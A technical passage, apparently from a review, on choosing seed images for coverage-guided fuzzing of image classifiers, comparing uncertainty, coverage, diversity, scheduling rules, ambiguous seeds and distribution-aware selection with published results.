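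Images with a low top probability revealed 2.7 to 4.7 times as many faults as random images. With sets of 500, they revealed only 1.9 to 3.0 times as many.

Uncertain images reveal more faults than random images because they produce more errors. The 12-layer CIFAR-10 network was 83% accurate, so 100 random images should contain about 17 errors, and these revealed about 14 faults. On MNIST with LeNet-5, about 12 errors revealed 11 faults. Random images already revealed nearly one fault per error, so uncertain images could not do much better per error.

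DeepGD adds a measure of variety to Gini impurity. It places the features of the chosen images in the rows of a matrix V and computes their geometric diversity:

det(V × Vᵀ)

The score is the squared volume of the shape spanned by the images' feature vectors. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while two similar images with (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score only 0.01. An exact duplicate brings the score to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first.

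A genetic algorithm then searches for sets that are both uncertain and diverse. It starts with 700 random sets and repeatedly combines parts of promising ones, favouring their most uncertain images. It also replaces images that have low uncertainty and add little variety. After 300 rounds, it picks the set that comes closest to the best score on both measures. At 100 images, DeepGD was never more than five percentage points ahead of the better of the two uncertainty scores, so most of its performance seems to come from uncertainty.

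These experiments used unaltered images and counted existing misclassifications as faults. Testers normally remove misclassified images before choosing seeds. The results make it plausible that low-confidence seeds lead to varied failures, but nobody seems to have clustered the mutants to check.

### Choosing seeds for coverage

Zhi and colleagues measured variety by coverage. With k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), the finer of their two neuron criteria, each of a network's N neurons has k equal sections, and the coverage of a set of tests is

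sections reached / (k × N)

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5. Three test images that produce outputs of 1.2, 1.7 and 6.5 reach two of the five sections, or 40%. With the 1,000 sections per neuron that Zhi and colleagues used during testing, all three outputs would fall in different sections.

To choose seeds by corpus minimisation, they looked for a small set of images that reaches every section the whole pool reaches. They used only five sections per neuron here, to keep the computation manageable. The method is greedy, which means that it makes the best immediate choice at each step:

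1. List every section that some image in the pool reaches.
2. Pick the image that reaches the most sections still on the list, breaking ties at random.
3. Cross those sections off and remove the image from the pool.
4. Repeat until the set is full or the list is empty. If the list empties first, start again with the remaining images.

The result may not be the smallest possible set. Suppose image A reaches sections 1, 2, 3 and 4, image B reaches 1, 2 and 5, and image C reaches 3, 4 and 6. The method picks A first because it reaches the most sections, then adds B and C to reach 5 and 6, even though B and C alone reach all six.

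The table shows DeepHunter's results when guided by KMNC. Each cell gives the coverage of the tests generated from 200 seeds, then the number of failures. The last three rows show results for methods explained below.

| Starting set | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.3%; 1,136 | 57.2%; 5,705 | 72.3%; 6,401 |
| Low PCS | 61.8%; 6,883 | 45.2%; 15,839 | 68.9%; 18,511 |
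| Chosen for KMNC | 80.1%; 1,767 | 71.5%; 5,695 | 85.5%; 5,573 |
| Coverage first | 76.2%; 3,748 | 68.0%; 8,906 | 82.5%; 7,799 |
| Three goals at once | 70.2%; 5,136 | 58.3%; 14,633 | 80.4%; 9,321 |
| Pixel distance | 71.1%; 2,020 | 61.3%; 6,591 | 74.0%; 6,128 |

On Fashion-MNIST, low-PCS seeds, which the network classifies least confidently, led to nearly three times as many failures as random seeds, but their tests covered 12 percentage points less of the network's behaviour. Seeds chosen for coverage covered 14 points more than random seeds but led to no extra failures. Even the seeds classified most confidently, with 58.8% coverage, covered more than the low-PCS seeds.

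The size of this trade-off depends on the criterion. On Fashion-MNIST, plain neuron coverage was 60.9% for low-PCS seeds, 62.1% for random seeds and 62.6% for seeds chosen for that criterion. On SVHN, KMNC stayed near 1% for every starting set because a few extreme training images had stretched the neurons' ranges so far that most test images fell in the same sections.

Seeds chosen for coverage can save some time. On Fashion-MNIST, they took 75 seconds of testing to reach the 57.2% that random seeds reached in 550 seconds. Zhi and colleagues give the selection time as 400 seconds in one place and 100 in another, so the net saving was between 75 and 375 seconds.

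### Combining coverage, confidence and gradient

Zhi and colleagues' two mixed strategies combine coverage with low PCS and a large loss gradient. They compare seeds by dominance, which avoids weighing one goal against another. One seed dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose seed X has a PCS of 0.05, a gradient of 3, and 40 newly reached sections, while seed Y has a PCS of 0.10, a gradient of 2, and 30 new sections. X dominates Y. If seed Z has a PCS of 0.30, a gradient of 1, and 90 new sections, neither X nor Z dominates the other, so both remain candidates.

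The first strategy ranks seeds on all three goals at once. The second, "coverage first", fills part of the set with the greedy method and then chooses the rest by PCS and gradient. The greedy method chose 132 of the 200 seeds on Fashion-MNIST and 135 on CIFAR-10, presumably the number of images needed to reach every section on the list.

On Fashion-MNIST, ranking on three goals gave 92% as many failures as low PCS alone and slightly more coverage than random seeds, so the loss of coverage was avoidable, at least on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the same strategy had higher coverage but only half as many failures as low PCS. The coverage-first strategy favoured coverage on all three datasets, and choosing its seeds took only two minutes on the two greyscale ones.

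### Does coverage track the variety of failures?

Coverage is probably a poor measure of variety, which makes the trade-off matter less. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested coverage criteria on four datasets and five networks. Among unaltered images, coverage did not correlate with the number of fault clusters or with the diversity of the images. Geometric diversity did correlate with the number of faults, although it uses no information about the network under test.

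They also explain why earlier studies reached more favourable conclusions. Most had validated their criteria on adversarial images, which can cause unusual activity inside a network. Coverage therefore rises when a test set includes such images, but the same correlation disappears on natural images. Because a fuzzing tool produces altered images, coverage may be more informative for its output than for an ordinary test set. However, a criterion that responds to altered images does not necessarily distinguish between kinds of failure.

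Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, defended the general idea and blamed the existing criteria. They listed eight requirements for a good criterion, the first of which is to describe a neuron's continuous output precisely. Neither neuron coverage nor KMNC meets it. Their replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed.

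*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) identifies basic problems with NLC. Adding a test can lower the score, the same tests can score differently in a different order, and the score has no known upper limit. The first two would cause problems for seed selection. A greedy method assumes that adding an image never lowers the score, and a tester comparing two starting sets needs scores that do not depend on the order of the images.

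The choice of criterion may also matter less than this debate suggests. Vekariya and colleagues guided runs by each of seven criteria and scored the resulting failures on all seven. The scores were usually within about 5% of each other. On CIFAR-100, failures from runs guided by KMNC scored 75.8% on KMNC. Failures from runs guided by a much simpler measure, the distance between an image's activity and the average for its class, scored 79.8% on KMNC, and those runs took about two hours instead of six and a half days.

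Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem, so the Fashion-MNIST result is weak evidence that low-confidence seeds lead to less varied failures. Zhi and colleagues also measured coverage over all the generated tests, including mutants that the network classified correctly, so a run could have lower coverage overall and still produce more kinds of failure.

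### Choosing seeds that look different

Testers can also aim for variety directly by picking images that differ from each other. DeepMetis, a test generator, starts from a random image and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen, measured by the Euclidean distance between their pixels. Zhi and colleagues ran this selection method on all four datasets, and the results are in the "pixel distance" row of the table above.

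On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these seeds gave somewhat more coverage and more failures than random ones. On CIFAR-10, they raised KMNC by less than two points, produced slightly fewer failures, and lowered plain neuron coverage from 20.8% to 17.4%. Zhi and colleagues explain that pixel distance does not reflect how different two complex images are to the network.

The Euclidean distance between two images' pixel values can be larger when one is a brighter copy of the other than when they show different objects. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so brightening all of them by 60 gives a distance of 60 × √3,072, or about 3,300. Replacing an object that fills a 10-by-10 patch changes 300 pixel values, and if each changes by 100, the distance is only about 1,700. Digits on a black background have fewer irrelevant differences of this kind.

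DeepHyperion picks seeds that are far apart on features people can interpret, which for digits include boldness, smoothness, breaks in the line and rotation. Experts had judged these features meaningful, but they did not help much. With DeepHunter guided by KMNC, DeepHyperion's seeds found 1,267 failures on average, compared with 1,136 for random seeds, and their coverage was lower, at 67.6% compared with 70.3%. The features have to be redesigned for every new kind of image, which is why Zhi and colleagues tested DeepHyperion only on MNIST.

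Dan and colleagues replaced hand-made features with learned ones in AdapFuzzer. At each step, the tool samples some candidate images and adds the one that is farthest from its nearest existing seed. If candidate P is at distances 2 and 9 from the two existing seeds, and Q is at 5 and 6, the tool adds Q, because its nearest seed is 5 away and P's is 2 away. The first seed can be random or the most uncertain image in the pool.

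The distances come from networks trained to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. This should spread the seeds across classes, but it could hide differences within a class, such as those between a narrow 8 and a slanted one. Dan and colleagues expect the training to also preserve variety within classes. They report that AdapFuzzer finds more failures and reaches higher neuron coverage than other fuzzing tools, but it also makes mutants in a new way, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of seed choice.

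### How scheduling can undo a varied selection

A varied starting set is useful only if the tool uses all of it. TensorFuzz picks from the five newest images in the queue in about five sixths of its rounds and from the whole queue in the rest, so most of a run can go to a few surviving mutants of one seed.

DeepHunter makes an image less likely to be drawn each time it is used. If g is the number of times that the tool has mutated an image, its selection probability is

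P = 1 − g/γ while g < (1 − p_min) × γ, and p_min after that

The setting γ controls how fast the probability falls, and p_min keeps it from reaching zero. The weakness is that g is counted separately for each image, so every new mutant starts at zero. Images descended from one seed can therefore keep being chosen if many of them survive.

Vekariya and colleagues proposed Equalized Sampling, which keeps a single count for each original seed and its descendants. When the count exceeds a limit, normally 100, the tool skips that family and takes the next image in the queue.

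Suppose a queue holds eight images. Seed A's family has had 101 turns, all of them spent on A, and its five surviving mutants are the newest images in the queue. Seed B has had 20 turns and seed C none. For DeepHunter, let γ be 20 and p_min 0.1. A and B then have a value of 0.1, while C and the five mutants have 1 each. If the tool draws in proportion to these values, the chances for the next turn are:

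| Next turn goes to | TensorFuzz | DeepHunter | Equalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or its mutants | 96% | 82% | 0% |
| B or C | 4% | 18% | 100% |

In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) also made frequently used images less likely to be selected. They report that this raised coverage more than random or cluster-based sampling did, mainly late in a run, when new behaviour is harder to find.

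Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that a scheduler can waste much of the benefit of well-chosen seeds. Choosing seeds for KMNC instead of at random raised DeepHunter's coverage on Fashion-MNIST by 14.3 percentage points, but TensorFuzz's by only 7.4. On MNIST the gains were 9.8 and 3.8 points. On both datasets, DeepHunter reached higher coverage from random seeds than TensorFuzz did from chosen ones. The tools used the same limits on mutation but differ in more than scheduling, so scheduling may not account for the whole gap.

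A varied starting set can slow TensorFuzz. With plain neuron coverage on Fashion-MNIST, it found fewer failures as the number of seeds grew. Zhi and colleagues explain that a larger set covers more of the network at the start, so fewer mutants count as new. Fewer mutants then join the end of the queue, from which TensorFuzz takes most of its images.

### How many seeds lead to a failure

FuzzInsight (October 2026) is the largest comparison of scheduling rules so far. Vekariya and colleagues combined the three rules with seven coverage criteria on four datasets, running each of the 84 configurations for 15,000 rounds. One dataset was GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They started from every correctly classified test image and measured the share of these seeds that led to at least one failure.

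The results behind the averages given earlier (7.0% for TensorFuzz, 64.6% for DeepHunter and 77.6% for Equalized Sampling) vary widely between datasets. The coverage criterion made almost no difference. The table gives the results for the two better rules. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages.

| Dataset | Seeds | Rounds per seed | DeepHunter | Equalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
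| MNIST | 9,860 | 1.5 | 63.6% | about 79% |
| SVHN | 24,166 | 0.6 | 48.1% | 48.8% |
| GTSRB | 12,593 | 1.2 | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,400 | 2.0 | about 82% | 99.4% |

TensorFuzz's low share is close to what its selection rule predicts. Only about 2,500 of its 15,000 rounds, or one in six, draw from the whole queue. On SVHN, those rounds could reach at most about 10% of the seeds, and TensorFuzz found failures from less than 4.1%.

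Vekariya and colleagues attribute the near-tie on SVHN to seeds that fail to cause new activity in the network. A simpler explanation, the length of the run, may account for part of it. If each round mutates one image, 15,000 rounds can reach at most 62% of SVHN's 24,166 seeds, whichever rule picks them. A longer run might show a larger difference between the two rules.

The limit of 100 turns also seems to matter less than the name Equalized Sampling implies. If every family used all 100 turns, 15,000 rounds would cover only about 150 seeds. Since the tool found failures from thousands of seeds, it must have moved on from most of them long before they reached the limit. Setting the limit anywhere from 50 to 250 changed the share of seeds by only about one percentage point. The high share is probably due more to the order in which the tool works through the queue.

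### Even spreading and low confidence together

Equalized Sampling spreads the rounds over the whole pool, whereas low-confidence (low-PCS) selection ignores about 98% of the MNIST pool so that the tool can concentrate on the images most likely to fail. If failures are counted by parent seed, 200 selected images can give at most 200 distinct failures. Equalized Sampling found failures from about 7,800 MNIST seeds, but it had three times as many rounds, and many of those seeds may have failed for the same reason.

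The two ideas apply at different points, so a tester could use both by starting from 200 low-confidence seeds and then dividing the rounds evenly among them. With 5,000 rounds, each seed would get 25 turns. The tester would need to lower the usual limit of 100 turns per seed to about 25, because otherwise 50 seeds could use up the whole run.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines low-confidence seeds with a cap on turns. Vekariya and colleagues cited the work on seed selection but always started from the full pool. Zhi and colleagues varied the starting set but left each tool's scheduler unchanged. The two methods could overlap, because DeepHunter already spreads its rounds fairly widely. Combining them should help most with a tool like TensorFuzz, which would otherwise spend most of its rounds on the descendants of a few seeds.

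## When a seed is ambiguous, is the failure real?

The failure is not always real. If a mutation changes what an image shows, tools such as the one built by Vekariya and colleagues record a failure even when the classifier labels the new image correctly. This is more likely when the seed was already ambiguous. When people checked the failures that several other tools reported, they confirmed anywhere from 4% to 100% of them, but no study seems to have measured how that share depends on the classifier's confidence in the seeds.

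### Two causes of low confidence

Suppose a seed labelled 4 has an almost closed top, so it resembles a 9. Of 50 people, 30 call it a 4 and 20 call it a 9. The classifier gives 4 a probability of 0.52 and 9 a probability of 0.45. A slight blur closes the gap at the top, and the classifier switches to 9. The tool records a failure because the seed's label is 4. But if 35 of the 50 people call the blurred image a 9, the classifier has made no error.

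Suppose another 4 has a wide open top but a slant that few training images share. All 50 people call it a 4 before and after the blur. The classifier gives it the same probabilities as the other seed and also switches to 9, but this time the failure is real. Both seeds have a PCS of 0.07, so a tester cannot use PCS to tell them apart.

Uncertainty about an image's class is aleatoric if it comes from the image and epistemic if it comes from gaps in the model's learning. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct, regardless of what any model predicts. An image on a model's decision boundary may be ambiguous, clear or unrecognisable.

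A good classifier's boundary between 4 and 9 should run through the ambiguous images. If it runs through clear 4s instead, those on the 9 side are errors. The most useful seeds are therefore images that are clear to people but that the model classifies with low confidence.

### How many uncertain images are unclear to people?

Probably few MNIST images are ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 test images on which a standard classifier's predictions had the highest entropy and looked through them for ambiguous digits. They picked out only 18, and considered just a few of those clearly ambiguous. Some of the other 282 were not recognisable as digits, and others were ordinary digits that the classifier had no good reason to be unsure about.

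A starting set of 200 low-PCS digits would come from much the same part of the pool. If 6% of them were ambiguous, as in this count, the set would contain 12 ambiguous seeds. DeepHunter found 8,455 failures from such a set, so 12 seeds with an average share would account for about 500 of them. This estimate is rough, because one team judged the images by eye and the 300 probably included some that the network misclassified, which testers normally remove.

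The data are better for small colour photographs, because thousands of people have labelled them. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*) collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. Each of 2,571 participants sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with an obvious image every 20 trials to check their attention. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each class for each image.

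Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned these votes into a score for each image:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

For the 4 that resembles a 9, the score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. After the blur, it is 1 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.4. The score runs from 0 to 2, and a value above 1 means another label is more popular than the official one. If the official label is the most popular, the score equals 1 minus the PCS of the people's votes.

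More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, and only about 2% score above 0.7. Classifiers are more likely to misclassify disputed images. The images that state-of-the-art robust networks misclassified had average scores of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Even so, most errors are on images that people do not seriously dispute, because with an average of at most 0.23, no more than a third of the misclassified images can score above 0.7.

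Disputed images also fail more easily under attack. Zhang and Evans let an adversarially trained network skip the most disputed 2% of the test images, and its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% without an attack and from 59.5% to 60.4% with one. These figures imply that the network correctly classified about 120 of the 200 skipped images before the attack and only about 30 after it. The attack therefore succeeded on roughly three quarters of those 120, compared with a third of all correctly classified images. Disputed images still accounted for only about 3% of the attack's successes because there are so few of them. Their share would be larger in a set of low-confidence seeds, but how much larger is unknown.

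### Can a score separate the two causes?

A network's confidence alone is a poor guide to what people see. Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary networks often agree with people on the most likely label but distribute the remaining probability differently. Some assign far too much confidence to a label that people dispute, and others assign too little to one that people find obvious. Training a network further on people's votes instead of the official labels reduced this mismatch. For VGG, a standard design, one measure of the mismatch was 0.34 after such training, compared with 0.54 after the same amount of training on official labels.

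Zhang and Evans tried to use a model's predicted probabilities to find mislabelled images, but the images they found did not match the ones that people identified. Low confidence also does not always indicate a misclassification. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) generated images that networks classified correctly but with high uncertainty. When they mixed these into ordinary test data, methods for finding misclassified images became 52% less effective on average.

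To test uncertainty scores on ambiguity directly, Weiss and colleagues needed many ambiguous images. They built them as follows:

1. For each pair of classes, say 4 and 9, they trained an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder, as in latent-space mutation) on images of those two classes only. The training pushed the codes of the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them.
2. They took codes from the gap and decoded them into images, which tended to combine features of both digits.
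3. Another network, trained alongside the autoencoder, estimated how strongly each code belonged to each class. This gave each image a label such as 55% 4 and 45% 9.
4. For the test set, they kept only images for which the two probabilities differed by at most 0.25.

They then measured how well 16 scores separated ordinary images from ambiguous ones, corrupted ones, and invalid ones, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The table shows the AUROC for some of these scores, first on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

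| Score | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.96; 0.91 | 0.78; 0.70 | 0.79; 0.72 |
| Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) | 0.17; 0.16 | 0.73; 0.74 | 0.77; 0.86 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.48; 0.31 | 0.87; 0.85 | 0.98; 0.90 |
| Average confidence of 20 networks | 0.97; 0.90 | 0.84; 0.75 | 0.85; 0.64 |
| Disagreement among 20 networks | 0.84; 0.57 | 0.84; 0.76 | 0.88; 0.70 |

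PCS detects ambiguous images best, but it also responds to the other kinds, so a low value alone doesn't show what caused it. Surprise hardly responds to ambiguity. With LSA, the ordinary image was more surprising in over 80% of pairs. A tester could therefore check surprise when PCS is low. Low surprise would suggest an ambiguous image, and high surprise would suggest one that is unlike the training data.

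This combination may not work on an ordinary network. Weiss and colleagues trained all the networks in this comparison on data that included ambiguous images, so that such images would be familiar. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 could be both uncertain and surprising to a network trained only on normal digits. Each comparison also used ordinary images as the baseline, so none shows how well a score separates ambiguous images from clear ones that the network has not learned.

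The ambiguous images have limits too. Software assigned their labels, and the team checked 300 images per dataset by eye but did not run a study with independent judges. Most of the digits looked ambiguous to them, though one was plainly a 0 with a barely visible line through it. On Fashion-MNIST, many images overlaid two items, such as a bag and a shoe, that nobody would confuse in real life.

### How many failures do people confirm?

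A failure can be unreal in two ways. The mutant may be invalid, so that people cannot confidently give it any label from the classifier's list. Or it may be valid but show a different class from its seed, like the 4 that becomes a 9. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured both with 220 people. They ran five tools on MNIST and SVHN, using only 5s as seeds, until each tool had produced 100 misclassified images per dataset. Two people labelled each image and could choose "not a digit".

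DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws the outline of the digit. In the table, "valid" is the share of images that people could label, excluding those whose validity the two people disagreed about. "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5. "Confirmed" is the number of the original 100 that pass every check, calculated from the published counts.

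| Tool | MNIST: valid | Label kept | Confirmed | SVHN: valid | Label kept | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 69 | 77% | 79% | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 98 | 96% | 50% | 35 |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 56 | 90% | 9% | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 50 | 81% | 46% | 28 |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 89 | 61% | 9% | 4 |

On MNIST, nearly all of SINVAD's and Feature Perturbations' images were recognisable digits, but almost half were no longer 5s. On SVHN, SINVAD's images mostly looked like real house numbers, but only 6 of its 100 reported failures were confirmed, and the classifier may have been right in many of the others.

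DLFuzz's result on SVHN is harder to explain. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, which should not change the digit people see, and on MNIST it almost never did. The cause may be the seeds. SVHN photographs are small and blurry and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have disagreed with the official labels even before DLFuzz altered the images. Asking people to label the unaltered seeds as well would settle this.

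The ImageNet results come from only 20 images per tool, and every seed was a picture of pizza. People confirmed all 20 of Feature Perturbations' failures, 19 of DLFuzz's, 17 of DeepXplore's and 5 of SINVAD's. DeepJanus had no suitable way to represent photographs.

Newer generators can preserve labels well. *DILLEMA* (2025), which alters images using language and image-generation models, reports that people assigned the original label to 299 of 300 altered ImageNet images. In driving scenes, vehicles were preserved in every case judged, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13. However, the 300 images were a random sample of everything the tool generated, while participants in Riccio and Tonella's study saw only misclassified images. An altered image whose true label has changed is more likely to be counted as misclassified, so the share of genuine failures among misclassified images could be lower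 than 299 in 300.

Software can replace only part of this human checking. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that accept an image if an autoencoder trained on the original data can reconstruct it well. Their results matched human judgments of validity on 78% of images, but the programs do not check the label. Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's SVHN images. Similarity measures such as the one Mzoughi and colleagues used to judge naturalness do not check the label either, and a tiny change can turn an unclear 4 into a 9.

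### What varying the seeds' confidence would show

Riccio and Tonella held the seed class constant and did not vary confidence. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, come closest to doing so. Their seeds are codes for a generative model instead of existing images. They first checked that the classifier gave the decoded image the intended label, with a minimum top probability and a minimum PCS. They then varied truncation, a setting that pulls each code towards the average code:

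w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original code and w̄ is the average code. Setting ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged, and lower values give more typical images, usually with higher classifier confidence. For each setting, two people judged 25 images that the classifier had misclassified. On MNIST, they accepted 11 of 25 without truncation (ψ = 1) and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, they accepted 13 and 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Fashion-MNIST, they accepted at least 22 of 25 at every setting.

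Truncation changes the image as well as the confidence, so this result is not clear evidence that more confident seeds lead to more genuine failures. Another result points the other way. In an adaptive version of the experiment, Merabishvili and colleagues reduced ψ for codes that failed the initial check until they passed, instead of discarding them. On MNIST, 12 of the 15 failures that people accepted came from these adjusted codes, which tend to lie close to the decision boundary. The adaptive version also needed only 161 codes to produce its 25 images, compared with 455 at ψ = 0.6.

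The validity of failures from low-confidence seeds has therefore not been measured. A simple experiment would be to mutate 200 low-PCS images and 200 random ones with the same tool, then ask people to label the seeds and a sample of the failures. If people confirmed 80% of the failures from random seeds and 60% of those from low-PCS seeds, the threefold advantage of low-PCS seeds in raw failure counts would shrink to 2.25. To cancel the advantage, the confirmed share for low-PCS seeds would have to be a third of the share for random seeds.

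### Exclude unclear seeds, or keep them?

The argument for excluding ambiguous seeds is that a classifier can be wrong only about an image that has a correct label. Riccio and Tonella count an input as valid only if a person can confidently label it, which rules out a digit that half of people call a 4 and half a 9. Keeping such a digit makes the classifier look less robust than it is. Developers also cannot do much about the result, because more training data cannot provide a single right answer where none exists. Weiss and colleagues recommend giving ambiguous images the lowest priority, or leaving them out, when choosing data for retraining.

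But they recommend giving ambiguous images high priority in testing. A deployed classifier will sometimes receive unclear images and should signal uncertainty when it does. Their example is a cancer scan with too little information for a diagnosis. A system that detects this can report a probability, and the patient can decide whether to have further tests. A test set without such scans cannot show whether the system would give a confident answer instead.

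These positions conflict only if the tester uses the same rule for every seed. For a clear 4, any other answer is a failure. For an image between 4 and 9, the tester can accept either digit and count a failure only if the classifier gives a different answer, such as 3, or is almost certain of one digit when people are divided. Weiss and colleagues' results suggest that this rule would expose many faults. Networks trained only on normal MNIST digits ranked the intended pair as their top two classes for just 32% of ambiguous images. Training on ambiguous images as well raised this to 95%. Some of the first networks' errors may have been due to the images' artificial look, so these networks might do better on natural ambiguous digits.

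### Filters for unclear seeds

Testers who want to exclude unclear seeds, or test them separately, have three practical options.

The most direct way to check whether a seed is ambiguous is to ask people. Each CIFAR-10H participant labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes for $1.50. At that rate, 51 people could each label a starting set of 200 seeds for about $77 in total. Removing images with a label uncertainty above 0.7 would discard about 2% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and probably more of a low-confidence set. Some of the discarded images would be clear to an expert, though, so medical scans or photos of rare bird species need qualified labellers, who cost much more.

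It takes less work to compare several independently trained networks. If five networks all give 4 and 9 a probability of about 0.5 each, that suggests the image is unclear. If three give 4 a probability of 0.95 and two give 9 the same, the average is also uncertain, but the cause is more likely to be differences in what the networks learned. The Fashion-MNIST results above support this, since average confidence was good at detecting ambiguity (0.90) and disagreement was close to guessing (0.57). On MNIST, disagreement also rose for ambiguous images, so the separation was less clear. Discarding every image on which all the networks are uncertain would also remove clear images, such as 4s written in a style missing from the training data, and these are some of the failures that testers most want to find.

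The simplest filter is a minimum confidence, like the one Merabishvili and colleagues applied, but it removes the seeds that low-confidence selection is meant to find. Weiss and colleagues' count suggests that removing the 300 most uncertain MNIST images would discard about 16 other images for every one that might be ambiguous. Some ambiguous images would also remain, because ordinary networks are sometimes confident about them.

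None of these filters checks the mutants. A clear seed can still become an unclear image, as SINVAD's 5s did, so people also need to look at some of the failures. A random sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share of genuine failures to within about ten percentage points. Taking each image from a different seed prevents one unclear digit from dominating the sample. It also helps to let people answer "Unsure." *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of these answers separately from the share of images that kept their label, so readers can distinguish mutants that changed class from mutants that nobody could classify.

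## Should seeds be images that are likely to occur in use?

Common images make better seeds if the aim is to reduce the errors ordinary users encounter. They are a poor choice for testing resistance to attackers, and they can miss rare but dangerous situations. One research group tested the idea on small images and got good results, but its method depends on estimating how common each image is, and such estimates are unreliable for photographs.

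### Failures that users would seldom meet

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, object to tests that only try to find as many failures as possible. Such tests can devote most of the testing effort to images that rarely occur in use, and fixing those failures barely improves the system. They give the example of ordinary software, where about a third of the bugs in some systems would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. The same objection applies to low-confidence seeds, since a classifier may be uncertain about an image because few images resemble it.

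An operational profile describes how often a system will receive each kind of input. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) recommended using it to divide development effort among a program's functions. For an image classifier, the profile is a probability distribution over all possible images. Zhao and colleagues define an operational adversarial example as one with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This is stricter than requiring realism, since a photograph of a horse on a motorway is realistic but few car cameras will ever record one.

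Suppose a tester can choose between two seeds. The region around each contains the seed and its small variations.

| Region | Share of inputs in use | Share of those that fail | Failures per 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 500 |
| B | 0.2% | 60% | 120 |

Fixing A would prevent about four times as many failures as fixing B, because failures from A make up 0.5% of all inputs and failures from B make up 0.12%. Choosing by fragility alone puts B first.

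Choosing seeds by frequency alone doesn't work well either, because a good classifier gets most common images right, so the tester finds few failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore want seeds that are both common and fragile.

How much frequency matters depends on whether common images are more or less fragile than rare ones. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided images into small cells by their features and estimated the failure rate in the most common cells. On MNIST, the average failure rate was 10.7% with cells weighted equally and 3.7% with cells weighted by frequency. On CIFAR-10, the two averages were almost the same, at 23.8% and 23.4%.

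### Hierarchical Distribution-Aware testing

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a complete method, HDA, which chooses seeds by how frequent their features are and chooses among their mutants by image quality.

Local robustness is the share of inputs in the region η around a seed that the classifier labels correctly:

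R_l(η, y) = ∫ I(x) p_l(x | x ∈ η) dx, over all x in η

Here y is the seed's correct label, I(x) is 1 if the classifier gives x that label and 0 otherwise, and p_l is the probability of each image within the region. Global robustness adds up the regions, weighting each by its probability p_g:

R_g = Σ p_g(x ∈ η) × R_l(η, y)

In the example, region A has a local robustness of 0.9 and a weight of 0.05. Computing R_g exactly would mean testing a huge number of regions, so HDA looks for the seeds that probably matter most to it:

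1. Train an autoencoder on the training images, with latent codes of 4 to 32 numbers, depending on the dataset.
2. Estimate the density of the training images' codes by averaging bell-shaped bumps, as LSA does for activation traces. The encoder is less certain about some codes than others, and those get wider bumps.
3. For each candidate seed, look up the density at its code and compute a quick indicator of fragility.
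4. Rescale the two numbers to a common range, multiply them, and keep the seeds with the highest products.
5. Divide the planned number of mutants among the seeds in proportion to their density.

The tester needs an indicator because measuring local robustness directly would require the search the tester is trying to avoid. Huang and colleagues tried two indicators. The first is the steepness of the network's output at the seed, which requires gradients. The second is a separation score, which requires only the network's outputs. It is the smallest difference between the output for the seed and the output for any image of another class. A seed with a small score counts as fragile. There may well be a 9 with nearly the same output as the sloppy 8, but there probably isn't one for the clear 8.

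On 1,000 random test images from each of five datasets, the strength of the correlation with measured local robustness was 0.60 to 0.75 for steepness and 0.56 to 0.79 for separation. Huang and colleagues used separation in the rest of their experiments.

### The search around each seed

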